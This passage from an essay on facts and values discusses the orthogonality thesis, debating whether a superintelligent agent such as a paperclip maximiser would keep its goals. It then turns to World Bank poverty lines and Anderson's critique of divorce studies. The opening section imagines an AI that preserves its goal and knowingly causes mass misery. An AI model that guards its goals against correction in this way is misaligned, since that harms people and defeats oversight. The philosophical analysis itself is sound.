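Bostrom had already discussed Parfit's example and drawn the opposite lesson. Perhaps the man is irrational, but he can still predict and plan extremely well, and that is all Bostrom means by intelligence. There might even be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but an agent could lack the faculty needed to understand them and still be very good at getting what it wants. Parfit's example is also awkward for the realist because the man has no false beliefs. He knows exactly how much Tuesday will hurt, so more information wouldn't obviously help him.

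One reader of the blogger's essay compared moral starting points to Euclid's axioms. Mathematicians took Euclid's assumption about parallel lines for granted for centuries before they found consistent geometries without it. Perhaps there are also many consistent systems of value, and careful reasoning leads each agent to the one nearest its starting point. A realist can answer that reasoning sometimes lets people grasp truths they had missed, as well as removing inconsistencies. That may be so, but the realist has to show that this happens in ethics, and that an agent which grasped a moral truth would care about it. Many people believe they ought to give more to charity but don't. The blogger attributes such failures to human weakness of will, which a fully rational machine would not have. This comes close to making concern for morality part of the definition of "rational", whereas Bostrom's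 claim was about intelligence.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a related objection that doesn't need moral realism. They said that arguments about dangerous AI assume an agent intelligent enough to think about anything, so it ought to be able to think about whether its own goal is good. Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that it could, and imagines a paperclip maximiser wondering whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It would judge this by its existing standard, the number of paperclips. Switching goals would lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has. Häggström expects such agents to change their final goals rarely or never, except in special strategic situations. For example, a more powerful agent that could read the maximiser's source code might give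 it a reason to change.

The reply works well for an agent with one explicit goal that it uses to judge everything, including its own future goals. But people have many conflicting aims that they only partly understand, and reflection sometimes changes what they care about. Whether a very intelligent machine would resemble Häggström's agent or a person probably depends on how it is built.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) proposes deliberately separating wisdom from intelligence, so that wisdom governs which goals a system pursues and intelligence is used to pursue them. But it cites the orthogonality thesis as a reason to think the two differ, so it can't add much support to the thesis. It also concedes that the boundary between wisdom and intelligence isn't sharp.

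### Values as a kind of fact

The neuroscientist Sam Harris argued in *The Moral Landscape* (2010) that values are facts about the well-being of conscious creatures. If he is right, science could in principle answer moral questions much as it answers questions about health. The psychologist Jordan Peterson has objected that there are too many facts to consider and they don't come ranked, so anyone who wants to act on them must already have a way to tell which are important. This is close to Weber's argument about endless facts, though Peterson uses it to defend religious traditions as a source of values.

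Harris can rank facts by how much they matter to well-being. He thinks everyone should accept this standard, because nobody can seriously doubt that the worst possible misery for everyone would be bad, and because every science has to start from some assumptions. This is a reasonable defence of caring about well-being, but it also supports most of Peterson's point, since Harris needs the standard before he can rank anything.

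Harris and Peterson never got this far when they first talked on Harris's podcast. Harris (2017) recalls that they spent two hours stuck on what it means to call a statement true. Peterson seemed to claim that beliefs are true if they are compatible with human survival and false if they get people killed. Harris replied that a swarm of disease-carrying insects could wipe out humanity without understanding the universe any better than we do. He is surely right, but Peterson could give up his theory of truth and keep his objection about ranking facts, which works just as well on the ordinary view of truth.

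In the same essay, Harris says that science presupposes certain values, such as logical consistency and respect for evidence. To find the cause of an illness, one ought to pay attention to what regularly precedes it in the body and its surroundings. He concludes that people can't reach an "is" without first obeying some "oughts", and that Hume's gap is therefore misleading. But his examples are epistemic values. A doctor can use them to decide how to investigate an illness, but they give her no reason to investigate illnesses rather than lawns.

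A paperclip maximiser could also agree with everything Harris believes about well-being. It could predict exactly how much misery its factories would cause and still build them. So even if Harris is right about what values are, it doesn't follow that an agent that knew all the facts about well-being would care about them.

In *Values Are Facts*, the economist Robin Hanson argues more broadly that three kinds of value are ordinary facts. An observer can work out what a creature values from what it does, from its attitudes towards possible actions, or from what its community approves of. He points out that people can therefore learn about their own values from history, biology and the behaviour of others, as well as from their intuitions. This is good advice, but as one of his readers objected, he may be confusing facts about what people value with facts about what is valuable. Someone can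 accept as a fact that the maximiser values paperclips and still think that paperclips are nearly worthless.

Hanson writes that he isn't sure what people could mean by "true real values" beyond his three kinds. If the phrase has no further meaning, a superintelligent agent has no further moral facts to discover, and the orthogonality thesis is easier to defend.

### Which goals would survive

The pseudonymous blogger lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but argues in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) that it would be unlikely to last. "Paperclip" is a human concept for pieces of bent wire, so the agent would have to keep translating it into new terms as its understanding of physics changed. It would also have to resist any change to itself that might make it more capable but less devoted to paperclips. Rivals that wanted only to become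 more intelligent would not have to do either, so over time they would tend to win.

The main evidence is human history. Evolution gave people crude urges, such as the urge to explore the next valley, and those urges have grown into projects like mapping the radiation left over from the early universe. On this view, the goals most likely to survive are those tied to intelligence itself.

Arbital's point about curiosity is a good reply to part of this. An agent can seek intelligence because it is useful for making paperclips, and if it plans well, it will do nearly everything that an agent valuing intelligence for its own sake would do. Remembering what the intelligence is for might take very little effort. One of lumpenspace's readers pointed out that ants do extremely well by fitting their surroundings closely, and that competition might favour huge numbers of simple agents that copy themselves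 quickly. If one agent defeated all its rivals early on, there might also be little selection left. Lumpenspace treats this last objection as the strongest, and answers that keeping control for ever would demand more and more intelligence.

Lumpenspace lists findings that would count against the argument, for instance that increasingly capable systems keep the literal goals they were trained on even when their understanding of the world changes greatly. The essay doesn't report a test of this, so its prediction is still mostly a conjecture. Even if the prediction is correct, it wouldn't help the moral realist, because a goal can persist without being worth pursuing, and Lumpenspace says the surviving agents needn't be kind to anyone.

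### Whether belief and value come apart

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that an agent's mind divides neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay as they are. Both sides usually take this division for granted. She thinks much of a mind is oblique, meaning that it changes as the agent becomes more intelligent but doesn't end up the same in every agent.

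One of her arguments is that observers can't always tell beliefs and values apart. In the example of the two fields, the agent that wants iron gives it a probability of 0.5, gains 6 if it digs and finds some, and loses 4 if it digs and finds none. A more optimistic agent might give iron a probability of 0.75 but gain only 4 from finding it and lose 8 from a useless hole. It expects 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8 = 1 from digging, as the first agent does, and the survey is worth 2 to both. Someone who watched them dig and buy surveys couldn't tell that their beliefs and values differed.

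Taylor doesn't consider this her strongest argument. It shows that behaviour fits more than one description, but an engineer who had built the two agents could perhaps look inside and find the difference. Her argument about changing concepts seems harder to answer. People state their goals in terms of what they think exists, and they change their minds about what exists as they learn more. Sometimes this is harmless. People went on wanting water after chemists found that it was made of hydrogen and oxygen. But someone who wants above all to save his soul, and then comes to believe souls don't exist, can't just translate the goal into new terms. If very intelligent agents often had to revise their goals like this, goals would depend partly on intelligence, contrary to the strong form of the thesis.

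Taylor's view shouldn't reassure people who expect intelligence to lead to the right values, since she also denies that all intelligent agents would converge on the same values. The programmer Wei Dai made this point in a comment on her essay, writing that it matters as much as ever which values advanced minds have, as long as they can end up with different ones.

Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, goes further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) and argues that an intelligence couldn't work at all without values to guide it. He describes values as "relevance filters". An animal's eyes pick out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignore the rest, and he thinks any real intelligence must do something similar because there are too many possibilities to consider. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns, has around 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games.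 Researchers call this difficulty the frame problem. Heylighen thinks an agent that first built a neutral model of the world and then consulted a single goal would never act.

If Heylighen is right that intelligence needs relevance filters, that is good evidence that inquiry depends on values of some kind. It is weaker evidence against the orthogonality thesis, because the filters needn't be humane. Chess programs have no aim except winning, yet they beat the best human players, partly because some have learned from practice which positions tend to lead to a win. A paperclip maximiser might learn in the same way which situations tend to lead to paperclips. Heylighen would answer that the real world is far more open-ended than chess, and that agents need many partly conflicting values to cope with it. That may be true of any agent people are likely to build, but he hasn't shown that an intelligent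 agent with a single aim is impossible.

He also argues that the thesis doesn't apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they learn human values and knowledge together from the same texts. He says a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material. Such models may well usually behave this way, but his claim covers only one way of building an agent. Those texts also include a great deal about swindlers and murderers, so a model that learns from them also learns how villains reason.

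None of these critics refutes the weak form of the thesis, which is enough to show that knowing more need not lead an agent to care about the right things. So pure-fact rationalists can't rely on the hope that someone who knew enough facts would also know which ones were important. But the thought experiment also requires that an agent's beliefs can be accurate whatever it wants. Defenders of the value-free ideal should be happy with this, since it is roughly what they ask of scientists. Some critics of the ideal should be less happy, because they think values are built into the concepts people use to describe facts. If they use the paperclip maximiser to argue that facts alone don't determine which facts are relevant, they are relying on a separation between facts and values that they deny elsewhere.

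The iron example makes the separation look easy because both agents would describe a lump of iron the same way. If the survey had counted the poor people in a district, the agents might have had to agree on what counts as poverty before they could agree on what the survey had found.

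## Counting the world's poor

The best-known count of poor people comes from the World Bank, which lends money to governments for development. Its *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) estimates that 811 million people, about one in ten, live on less than $3.00 a day, the Bank's standard for extreme poverty. The United Nations uses the Bank's estimates to track its goal of ending extreme poverty by 2030. To produce these estimates, statisticians have to reduce a family's living conditions to one amount of money, and somebody has to decide how much is enough.

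### From a household to a dollar figure

The World Bank's *Behind the numbers* outlines the process, which begins when national statistical offices send interviewers to a sample of homes. An interviewer might ask a family of five what they have eaten, bought, grown for themselves and received as gifts. The World Bank's *Constructing welfare aggregates* explains that statisticians then add up the value of the family's food, clothing and housing, and of the use they get from durable goods such as a bicycle. (Most rich countries ask about income instead.) The total doesn't directly reflect whether the family has a school, a clinic or a decent road nearby.

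Even the period a survey asks about can make a large difference. India's poverty rate for 2004–05 was 27.5 per cent when the survey asked about the past 30 days for everything, but 21.8 per cent when it asked about 7 or 30 days for food and tobacco and a year for other things. In a country of about 1.1 billion, that is a difference of roughly 60 million people. Epistemic values should be enough to choose between the two questionnaires, since the aim is to find out what people consumed. People forget purchases when asked about a long period, and they tend to include earlier purchases when asked about a short one.

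Suppose our family's total comes to 5,600 shillings a day. The Bank divides this by five and treats each person as consuming 1,120 shillings. This ignores any difference in what each member gets, although the Bank acknowledges in its handbook that women and girls often get less than an equal share. A girl who gets $2 worth of goods a day doesn't count as poor if her family averages $3.20 a head. The Bank also makes no adjustment for babies needing less food than adults. It keeps the simple division partly because researchers haven't agreed on a better scale for all countries, and partly because figures per head are easy to match with national accounts. These reasons are practical and don't imply that families share equally.

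Mancini and Vecchi (2022), in *On the Construction of a Consumption Aggregate for Inequality and Poverty Analysis*, explain why economists use consumption to measure welfare. If a woman could have bought a cheaper basket of goods but didn't, she presumably prefers the one she bought, so its cost can measure how well off she is. To compare people this way, economists have to assume that everyone chooses what suits them best, has the same tastes and needs, and faces the same prices, and that everything that matters to them has a price. Statisticians then adjust for some of the ways these assumptions are false.

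Mancini and Vecchi say that this measure depends on the consumer's own tastes rather than any "normative idea" of what is best for her. But respect for people's own choices is also a value, and it gives odd results when people have no good choices. A family that starts buying medicine for a sick child may appear better off than before. Slides from a workshop at LIS, a data centre for household surveys, call health spending "a regrettable necessity" but recommend counting it anyway, since bottled water and home security systems are regrettable necessities too.

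Next, the Bank converts the shillings into "international dollars" using purchasing power parities (PPPs). A PPP is the number of shillings it takes to buy what one dollar buys in the United States. If the PPP is 400, each member of our family consumes $2.80 a day. But a PPP is an average over everything the country buys. Suppose it takes 500 shillings to buy a dollar's worth of food and only 300 to buy a dollar's worth of services. If the family buys only food, each member really consumes $2.24 a day. The economist Sanjay Reddy and the philosopher Thomas Pogge made this kind of objection in *How Not to Count the Poor*. Services tend to be cheap in poor countries, but very poor people buy few of them, so the average can exaggerate what they can afford.

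Michailis Moatsos argues in The India Forum's *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (2025) that the programme that calculates PPPs exists to compare whole economies and average households, and that nobody has shown that one dollar figure buys the same standard of living everywhere. He notes that the Bank has put India's poverty rate for 2011 at 22.83, 16.22 and 27.12 per cent, using three successive rounds of price data and the poverty line that went with each. All three figures are for the same year, so the differences come from changes in measurement rather than in anyone's living standards. Prices probably don't explain all of the differences, because the Bank also changed how it measured consumption in India.

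Finally, if a country has no recent survey, the Bank projects from an old one using economic growth. If there is no survey at all, it predicts consumption from other facts about the country.

### Where the line comes from

Whether our family is poor on $2.80 a day depends on the poverty line. In 1990, researchers looked up the national poverty lines of some of the world's poorest countries and found that six of them were worth about a dollar a day. The Bank still uses much the same method. For the current line, it took the national lines of 23 low-income countries, picked the middle one, Burkina Faso's $3.04, and rounded it to $3.00.

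Governments in poor countries typically set their poverty lines by pricing a basket of food that people there eat and adding an allowance for other things. Each country has to decide how much food is enough and which other things are necessary, and their decisions differ. According to Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025), the lines of low-income countries range from about $1.50 to $5. The World Bank discards this variation when it takes the median.

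Moatsos tested a single poverty line on the European Union, where researchers had worked out a separate but comparable line for each country. When he replaced those lines with their median, $21.82 a day, the number of people counted as poor fell by 82 per cent in Finland and rose by 56 per cent in Romania. The errors may differ among poor countries, but there is no obvious reason they would disappear.

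In 2016, a commission led by the economist Tony Atkinson advised the World Bank to add a measure based directly on the cost of basic needs. The Bank declined, saying that telling countries how to measure poverty would be "paternalistic and disrespectful". Deference to governments is a political value, and a respectable one. But a government that wants to look successful has a reason to set its own poverty line low, and the people below the line may not have had much say in where it was set.

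The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) replaced the previous line of $2.15, in 2017 prices, with $3.00, in 2021 prices. The update raised the estimate of extreme poverty in 2022 from 713 million people to 838 million. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2022), the previous change, from $1.90 to $2.15, had left the line's purchasing power almost the same. In 2025, however, new price data explained only about 35 cents of the 85-cent rise. Most of the rest came from countries that had raised their national lines.

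The higher count didn't mean the world had become poorer. In the new data, people at the edge of the poorest tenth could buy about 16 per cent more than in the old data. Our World in Data calculates that if the Bank had raised the line only in step with American inflation, to $2.38, it would have counted about 540 million extremely poor people in 2024, rather than the 817 million it counted with the $3.00 line. Our family on $2.80 is extremely poor by the $3.00 line but not by the $2.38 line.

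The World Bank denies that its new poverty line reflects "rising ambitions". Several countries, mostly in West Africa, had started using better surveys, which picked up more of what people consumed, such as meals away from home. The same families appeared to consume more, so governments raised their poverty lines to match. This is a good reason for those countries to raise their own lines. It is a weaker reason to apply the new line to a country that still uses an older survey, because the Bank would be comparing an undercount of consumption with a line designed for a fuller count, and would probably find too many poor people.

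The Bank has since kept the line at $3.00 but continued to revise its estimates as new surveys come in. In September the World Bank (2025) raised its estimate of the poverty rate for 2024 from 10.0 to 10.3 per cent in an update that added data for Nigeria. In March the World Bank (2026) raised its estimate of the same rate to 10.4 per cent in an update that added data for Pakistan.

### Two headlines from the same surveys

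According to the World Bank's *Poverty* overview, the number of people living on less than $3.00 a day fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026. But the Bank also has a line of $8.30 a day, which is typical of upper-middle-income countries. By that standard, 3.7 billion people were poor in 1990 and 3.8 billion in 2022, and the Bank's estimate for 2026 is again 3.7 billion. So one newspaper could truthfully report that the number of poor people has fallen by almost two thirds since 1990, and another that it has hardly changed. A third could add that the share of people living on less than $8.30 has dropped from about 70 per cent to less than half, because the world's population has grown from about 5.3 billion to more than 8 billion.

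The choice of starting year matters too. HumanProgress' *Global extreme poverty rate fell from 2022 to 2025* presents the Bank's data as encouraging, while the Bank's own 2026 report describes a standstill because the rate is the same as it was in 2019.

In 2019, after Bill Gates shared a chart of falling extreme poverty, the anthropologist Jason Hickel replied that the World Bank's poverty line was far too low for a decent life, and that about 4.2 billion people were living on less than $7.40 a day, more than in 1981. Max Roser of Our World in Data, the psychologist Steven Pinker and others stressed that the share of people in poverty had fallen, even at higher lines. Both claims can be true, because the number of poor people can rise while their share of a growing population falls. Someone who sees every additional poor person as a loss has reason to look at the number, while someone concerned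 with a person's chance of being poor has reason to look at the share. Hickel also argued that we should compare poverty with the world's ability to end it. That ability has grown enormously, so by this standard even a falling share could be a disgrace.

If the share of people below the poverty line has fallen for every possible line, people can agree that poverty has fallen by this measure without agreeing on a line. Economists call this condition stochastic dominance, and Mancini and Vecchi include it among their checks on poverty estimates. When it doesn't hold, whether the share has risen or fallen can depend on the line. Suppose five villagers consume $2, $2, $5, $10 and $20 a day, and ten years later the figures are $4, $4, $5, $7 and $20. The number of poor villagers has fallen from two to none if the line is $3, but has risen from three to four if it is $8.

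### What the rival measures put first

Critics who consider $3.00 a day too low need a way to choose a higher line. A proposal on the GlobalDev blog sets an upper line of at least $21.50 a day, in 2017 prices, because that is roughly where additional consumption starts to matter much less to people's well-being. Our World in Data points out that Britain's poverty line is close to $30 a day, and that 80 per cent of the world would be poor by that standard. Such a line may fairly reflect what people in Britain consider tolerable, but it does little to identify the people in most danger.

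The economic historian Robert Allen wanted a line with a clearer connection to survival. In a 2017 paper, he used linear programming to find the cheapest diet in each country that met nutritional requirements. He then added the cost of necessities such as housing and fuel, allowing for climate. Because the nutritional requirements are the same everywhere and the prices are local, he didn't need PPPs to set the lines. He found much more poverty than the Bank did, especially in Asia.

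The food requirements in Allen's method depend on what the food is supposed to make possible, as well as on physiology. People need more food to do heavy work than to survive. The cheapest adequate diet may also be so monotonous that hardly anyone would choose it. Allen gives physical need priority over the preferences that the standard economic approach puts first.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thought that poverty measures should cover not only money but also capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, such as be well nourished or appear in public without shame. A woman who uses a wheelchair may need much more money than her neighbour to get to work, so the same consumption can leave her with fewer capabilities. Reddy and Pogge proposed setting each country's poverty line at the cost of achieving a common set of basic capabilities.

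Mancini and Vecchi set Sen's approach aside because putting it into practice "remains a major challenge". Their worry is fair, because somebody has to choose the capabilities and decide how much each one counts, the same difficulty naturalists had with the features of a whale. The Bank publishes a separate multidimensional measure that includes education, clean water and electricity, but the $3.00 figure gets most of the attention.

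### Words that describe and judge

Poverty is a thick concept, because calling a family poor describes what they have and normally also judges that it isn't enough. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), the philosopher Hilary Putnam used the example of cruelty. A historian who writes that a king's cruelty provoked a rebellion both explains the rebellion and criticises the king. Putnam thought Amartya Sen's work showed that economists need such language to describe how well people live. Even "well nourished" describes a body by comparing it with how a body ought to be.

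The argument about thick concepts threatens the value-free ideal more than the argument in Putnam's *Beyond the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (1982) does, because the values in a word like "poverty" are moral and political. Putnam's argument, like Harris's later one, mainly concerned epistemic values such as coherence and simplicity.

One answer is that a thick concept can always be split into a neutral description and an attitude towards it. Jacobs (2013), in *The Fact/Value Distinction and the Social Sciences*, reports Philippa Foot's objection that people can't use a word like "courage" competently unless they understand why courage is a good thing. The same seems true of poverty. Someone who had learned only that poor families lack shoes and meat wouldn't know whether to call a family poor because it has no telephone. She would also need to know what people use telephones for and how badly they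 manage without them. Foot's objection is persuasive about ordinary speech, but a statistician can still drop the ordinary word and define a new one.

In *Fact and Value*, Dupré imagines a psychologist who defines a violent boy as one who commits more than five acts of aggression an hour, and then assures the boy's parents that calling him violent is purely factual. Dupré replies that people aren't interested in such a number unless they know whether it is high or low, good or bad. The precise definition is useful only if it captures what people cared about when they used the vague word.

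Dupré makes a similar point about inflation. If luxuries become cheaper while food becomes more expensive, a general price index may not change, even though poor people are paying more. The best index depends on its purpose, such as protecting the value of pensions. He accepts that "electrons have negative charge" is free of such values, but he thinks this is because an electron's charge doesn't matter to anyone in daily life.

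The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls findings that use such concepts "mixed claims", meaning empirical hypotheses in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. "Economic growth reduces poverty" would be one, and LSE's *Value-Added Science* gives her example "Happiness is not always conducive to well-being". Weber's value-relevance explains why somebody studies poverty at all, but in a mixed claim a value judgement is part of what the finding means.

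In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, Alexandrova argues that scientists should follow rules for using mixed claims rather than try to get rid of them. They should make the value judgements explicit, check whether the result survives disagreement about them, and consult the people concerned. A fall in poverty at every possible line would pass the second test, at least for the choice of line.

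### Once the line is stated

Defenders of the value-free ideal reply that once somebody has stated a poverty line, the number of people living below it is a matter of fact. A socialist and a libertarian who use the same surveys and prices will get the same number. The statistician can leave the value judgement in an "if" clause, as in "if extreme poverty means living on less than $3.00 a day, then 811 million people are extremely poor." Ernest Nagel drew a similar distinction in *The Structure of Science* (1961) between judging how far something meets a standard and judging whether meeting it is good. A physiologist can find that an animal is anaemic without judging whether anaemia is bad.

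The reply is right about what makes the finding true. It also suggests a sensible way to publish statistics, which the World Bank partly follows. The Bank's website lets users set their own poverty lines, and its *Introducing the PIP Innovation Hub* presents a platform where they can see how other methods would change the estimates. This protects the autonomy of people who disagree with the Bank about what counts as poor.

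However, stating L doesn't make the claim precise. What counts as living below L also depends on the assumption that families share equally, the treatment of rent and medicine, the recall period and the PPPs. A statistician could put all of these into the "if" clause, but it might run to many pages, and few voters could tell which conditions they objected to. This problem is mostly practical, but it is serious for anyone who hopes readers will apply their own values to the result.

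The conditional claim also doesn't settle which L should be called poverty. We can count how many people live on less than $3.00, $3.17, $8.30 or $30, but the surveys don't establish which of these amounts is the point where people have too little. If the Bank reported only "consumption below $3.00", without the word "poverty", the number would be just as accurate, but nobody would know why governments should try to reduce it. When the Bank does use the word, it endorses a judgement about what people need, or at least passes on the judgement of the government whose poverty line was the median.

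A defender could answer that politicians should choose L and statisticians should then do the counting. This is close to the division of labour Weber wanted, and it does prevent anyone from deciding N on political grounds once L is fixed. But politicians can't choose L sensibly without knowing how people live at different levels of consumption, for example whether families on $3.00 a day skip meals or take their children out of school. Researchers have to decide which of these things to ask about, and for that they need some idea of what people ought to have.

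## What to measure in studies of divorce

Researchers who ask whether divorce harms people have to decide what counts as harm, and that decision affects what they record. In *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* (2004), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson used research on divorce to argue that moral and political values can improve a study as well as spoil it. One of her examples is Judith Wallerstein, a clinical psychologist in California who thought divorce scars children for life. The other is the psychologist Abigail Stewart, who wrote *Separating Together* (1997) with four colleagues. All five were feminists who thought divorce could bring gains as well as losses.

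Feminist philosophers had usually defended such research by saying that evidence supports a theory only together with background assumptions, which scientists are partly free to choose. Anderson found this defence too weak, because it leaves sexists just as free to choose assumptions that protect their own theories. She wanted a way to tell good uses of values from bad ones.

| | Wallerstein | Stewart's team |
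|---|---|---|
| Families | 60, with 131 children aged 3 to 18 | 100, with school-age children |
| Place | Marin County, California | Boston area |
| Source of families | mainly divorce lawyers | court lists of divorce cases |
| Length | 25 years | 18 months |
| Comparison | 44 adults whose parents stayed married, added at 25 years | other divorcing families |
| Main evidence | long clinical interviews | measures of adjustment, plus people's own accounts |

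### The question and the concepts

According to Anderson, people who idealise lifelong marriage tend to ask whether divorce has bad effects, and to answer by comparing divorced families with married ones. Stewart's team distrusted this comparison because it is hard to separate the effects of a divorce from those of the bad marriage before it. Anderson likens the comparison to judging hospitals by comparing the health of people inside and outside them. Researchers can try comparing only couples who fight a lot, but those who divorce will still differ from those who stay married, if only because they decided their problems were bad enough to end the marriage.

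Stewart's team asked how divorced families differed from one another and changed over time, which let them find out which families coped well and what helped. But a study of only divorcing families can't show whether the children would have been better off if their parents had stayed together, which is what many unhappy parents want to know. Wallerstein's comparison group, whatever its faults, at least addressed that question.

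The two teams also described divorce differently. One spoke of "trauma" and "loss", which are thick concepts, like poverty. "Trauma" suggests a sudden blow to a life that was going well, but at least one spouse has usually known for years that the marriage was failing. "Loss" draws attention to what the family had before. Stewart's team treated divorce as a long adjustment that might include personal growth, and its result as a family spread over two homes. Anderson says this longer view led the team to follow the same people over time.

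Her contrast is a little too neat, because Wallerstein followed her families for far longer. Wallerstein reported that some of the harm appeared only in young adulthood, too late for an 18-month study to find. She called this a "sleeper" effect (Los Angeles Times, 2012). *The Unexpected Legacy of Divorce* (Wallerstein and Lewis, 2004) also rejects the theory that the main danger to a child is losing contact with one parent, and calls the divorced family "a new kind of family", a description consistent with Stewart's view.

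### Whom to ask

Anderson's main complaint is about Wallerstein's sample. Families who come to a clinic are more likely than others to be coping badly, so researchers who study only them will tend to overestimate the harm of divorce. Accounts differ on whether Wallerstein did this. Wallerstein and Lewis say that lawyers referred the families, and that the study included only children who were developing normally and had never been referred to counselling for emotional problems. According to the Los Angeles Times, the families had sought marital counselling at her centre. The sociologist Paul Amato, in *Reconciling Divergent Perspectives* (2003), agrees that lawyers referred them, but adds that the researchers offered counselling in return for taking part, which may have attracted struggling parents.

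However they were recruited, many of the parents in Wallerstein's study had serious problems. In *Generation Ex-*, a review of her work in The Nation, the sociologist Andrew Cherlin cited an appendix to her 1980 book. It classed half the fathers and nearly half the mothers as moderately disturbed or often incapacitated by neuroses or addictions, and a further 15 per cent of fathers and 20 per cent of mothers as severely troubled. *Social Pseudoscience*, a column in the same magazine, adds that a quarter of the fathers beat their wives and that 32 of the 131 children had seen it happen.

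At the 25-year mark, Wallerstein and Lewis interviewed 93 of the children, who were by then 33 on average. Of these, 57 per cent had a bachelor's degree, compared with 90 per cent of the comparison group, and 60 per cent had married, compared with 80 per cent. Among the men, 42 per cent had never married or lived with a partner for more than six months, compared with 6 per cent. The divorce rate was 40 per cent, compared with 9 per cent.

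The comparison group came from the same schools and neighbourhoods, but Wallerstein and Lewis don't report matching it for parents' mental illness or violence. The group may also have been unusually fortunate, since its divorce rate was 9 per cent, while the national rate for people of that age was 35 per cent, much closer to the rate for Wallerstein's children of divorce.

Cherlin and his colleagues had avoided some of these problems by studying the records of several thousand British children from birth to age 33. They found that children whose parents would later divorce already had more emotional problems at age 7. The gap widened afterwards, and the researchers estimated that divorce raised the risk of emotional problems in young adulthood by 31 per cent, though the vast majority of children from divorced families had no serious problems. Neither Wallerstein nor Stewart could have measured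 the gap at age 7, because both started with families already breaking up. Amato concludes that larger studies mostly support Wallerstein's claim that divorce does lasting harm to some children, but show less harm than she reported.

Stewart's team found their families through the courts, so they could include people who would never have gone to a therapist. More mothers than fathers agreed to take part, and the team analysed the two groups separately to keep this from distorting the results. But the fathers who took part may still have differed from those who refused.

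### What to record

Stewart's team asked people how they felt about the changes in their lives and also recorded more objective outcomes. Seventy per cent of the women said their personalities had improved since the divorce. Other researchers had found that divorce leaves women poorer. Many women in Stewart's study said their incomes had fallen too, but they were pleased with the change because they now controlled the money they had. A study that recorded only income would have missed this. But most of these mothers already had jobs before they separated, according to the University of Michigan's *Divorce is not all broken homes and neglected children* (1997), so women who had never earned a wage might feel differently.

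The 70 per cent figure is hard to interpret without asking married women the same question, since many of them might also say that they had improved.

Wallerstein took feelings seriously too. Her interviewers spent about 15 hours on each family and gave the younger children dolls and two dollhouses. They learned of a boy who sat in a warm classroom for months without unbuttoning his heavy jacket, because he expected to have to leave at any moment. A standard checklist of bad behaviour would not have included that. They also recorded some gains. Those who got a good education did well at work, and many were proud of having learned to rely on their own judgement. So researchers who think of divorce as a loss can still notice benefits, though they may be less likely to ask about them.

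### How to analyse, and when to stop

Stewart's team asked whether children adjust better if they are good at seeing things from other people's point of view. On average, this skill made no difference. But children who had it adjusted better than other children when their parents fought a lot, and worse when their parents didn't, perhaps because a perceptive child who never sees a fight can't work out why the marriage ended. An average can hide this kind of pattern. If perceptive children scored 5 points higher than other children in high-conflict families and 5 points lower in low-conflict families, and there were equal numbers of both kinds of family, the average difference would be zero.

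Anderson thinks that researchers who believe one way of life suits everyone will be content with averages, while those who value individuality will look for such differences. This is plausible but loose. Researchers can also prefer averages because their samples are small. If a team looks for 20 such patterns and uses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, it should expect to find about one by chance even if none is real. Stewart's team had only 100 families, so it would be wise to repeat some of its findings with other families. (Many of the patterns it looked for did turn out to be insignificant.)

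The team also had to decide when to stop analyzing its data. It found that some children seemed to suffer from regular visits by their fathers, which it didn't want to believe. It kept analyzing and found that the harm occurred when the parents were still fighting, probably because the visits led to regular arguments. For these families, it could recommend more spontaneous visits, which seemed to work better, instead of telling fathers to stay away.

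Researchers who keep analyzing their data only when they dislike a result will end up with results they like. Stewart's team noticed this danger and reexamined a finding they had liked, that divorced mothers did better if they worked full-time. They found that this was true of mothers who had worked before the divorce, but that those who had been at home did worse if they took a job afterwards.

Amato notes that Wallerstein relied mainly on case studies. These have a different weakness. One woman said she couldn't leave her alcoholic boyfriend because his tears reminded her of her father crying as he left the family home. The interview is good evidence of how she understood her life, but much weaker evidence that she would have left the boyfriend if her parents had stayed married.

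### Anderson's test

Anderson holds that researchers use values illegitimately when those values "drive inquiry to a predetermined conclusion", and legitimately when the study's design leaves a fair possibility that the evidence will go against them.

Research can be biased in other ways and still pass this test. Someone who studies cancer through genetic tests and family histories will learn little about diet, but this does no harm as long as people remember the limitation. A study can also be more likely to find evidence for one side of a controversy. Anderson thinks the idea of divorce as pure loss has this fault. She doesn't think this makes the idea illegitimate, only less fruitful than Stewart's, which leads researchers to look for both good and bad effects.

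Stewart's team passes the test fairly easily, since it reported unwelcome results about fathers' visits and mothers' jobs. Anderson thinks Wallerstein was entitled to look for trauma, because looking for it doesn't guarantee finding it, but that her sample was biased towards finding it. A researcher with no moral views about divorce could have made the same mistake, and the remedy would still have been a fairer sample. This distinction between having values and biasing a study is probably the most useful part of Anderson's argument.

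However, a design can be badly biased even if contrary findings are possible. Suppose that divorce has no lasting effect, and that 30 per cent of children with a disturbed parent become troubled adults, compared with 10 per cent of other children. If 60 per cent of the divorced families and 20 per cent of the comparison families include a disturbed parent, we should expect 22 per cent of the children of divorce to be troubled and 14 per cent of the comparison group. In samples as small as Wallerstein's, chance would sometimes reverse this gap and contradict her view, but the results would still be more likely to suggest that divorce does lasting harm.

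Anderson can answer that she asked for a *fair* possibility. That requirement rules out the design in this example, but it makes her test a matter of degree, and she doesn't say how far a design may favor one result. Her remedies, fair samples and equal scrutiny of welcome and unwelcome results, also work only if somebody notices the problem.

In *Comments on Anderson*, the philosopher Charles Mills (2006) sympathises with Anderson but suggests that an opponent could accept that people with strong values *can* do good research and still think such values usually do more harm than good, because people tie their values to their self-image and are slow to give them up. Anderson could reply that racist and sexist science shows only the danger of bad values, but Mills thinks the history fits either interpretation. One well-run study can't settle this, because the dispute is about how often values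 do harm.

### Learning that a value was wrong

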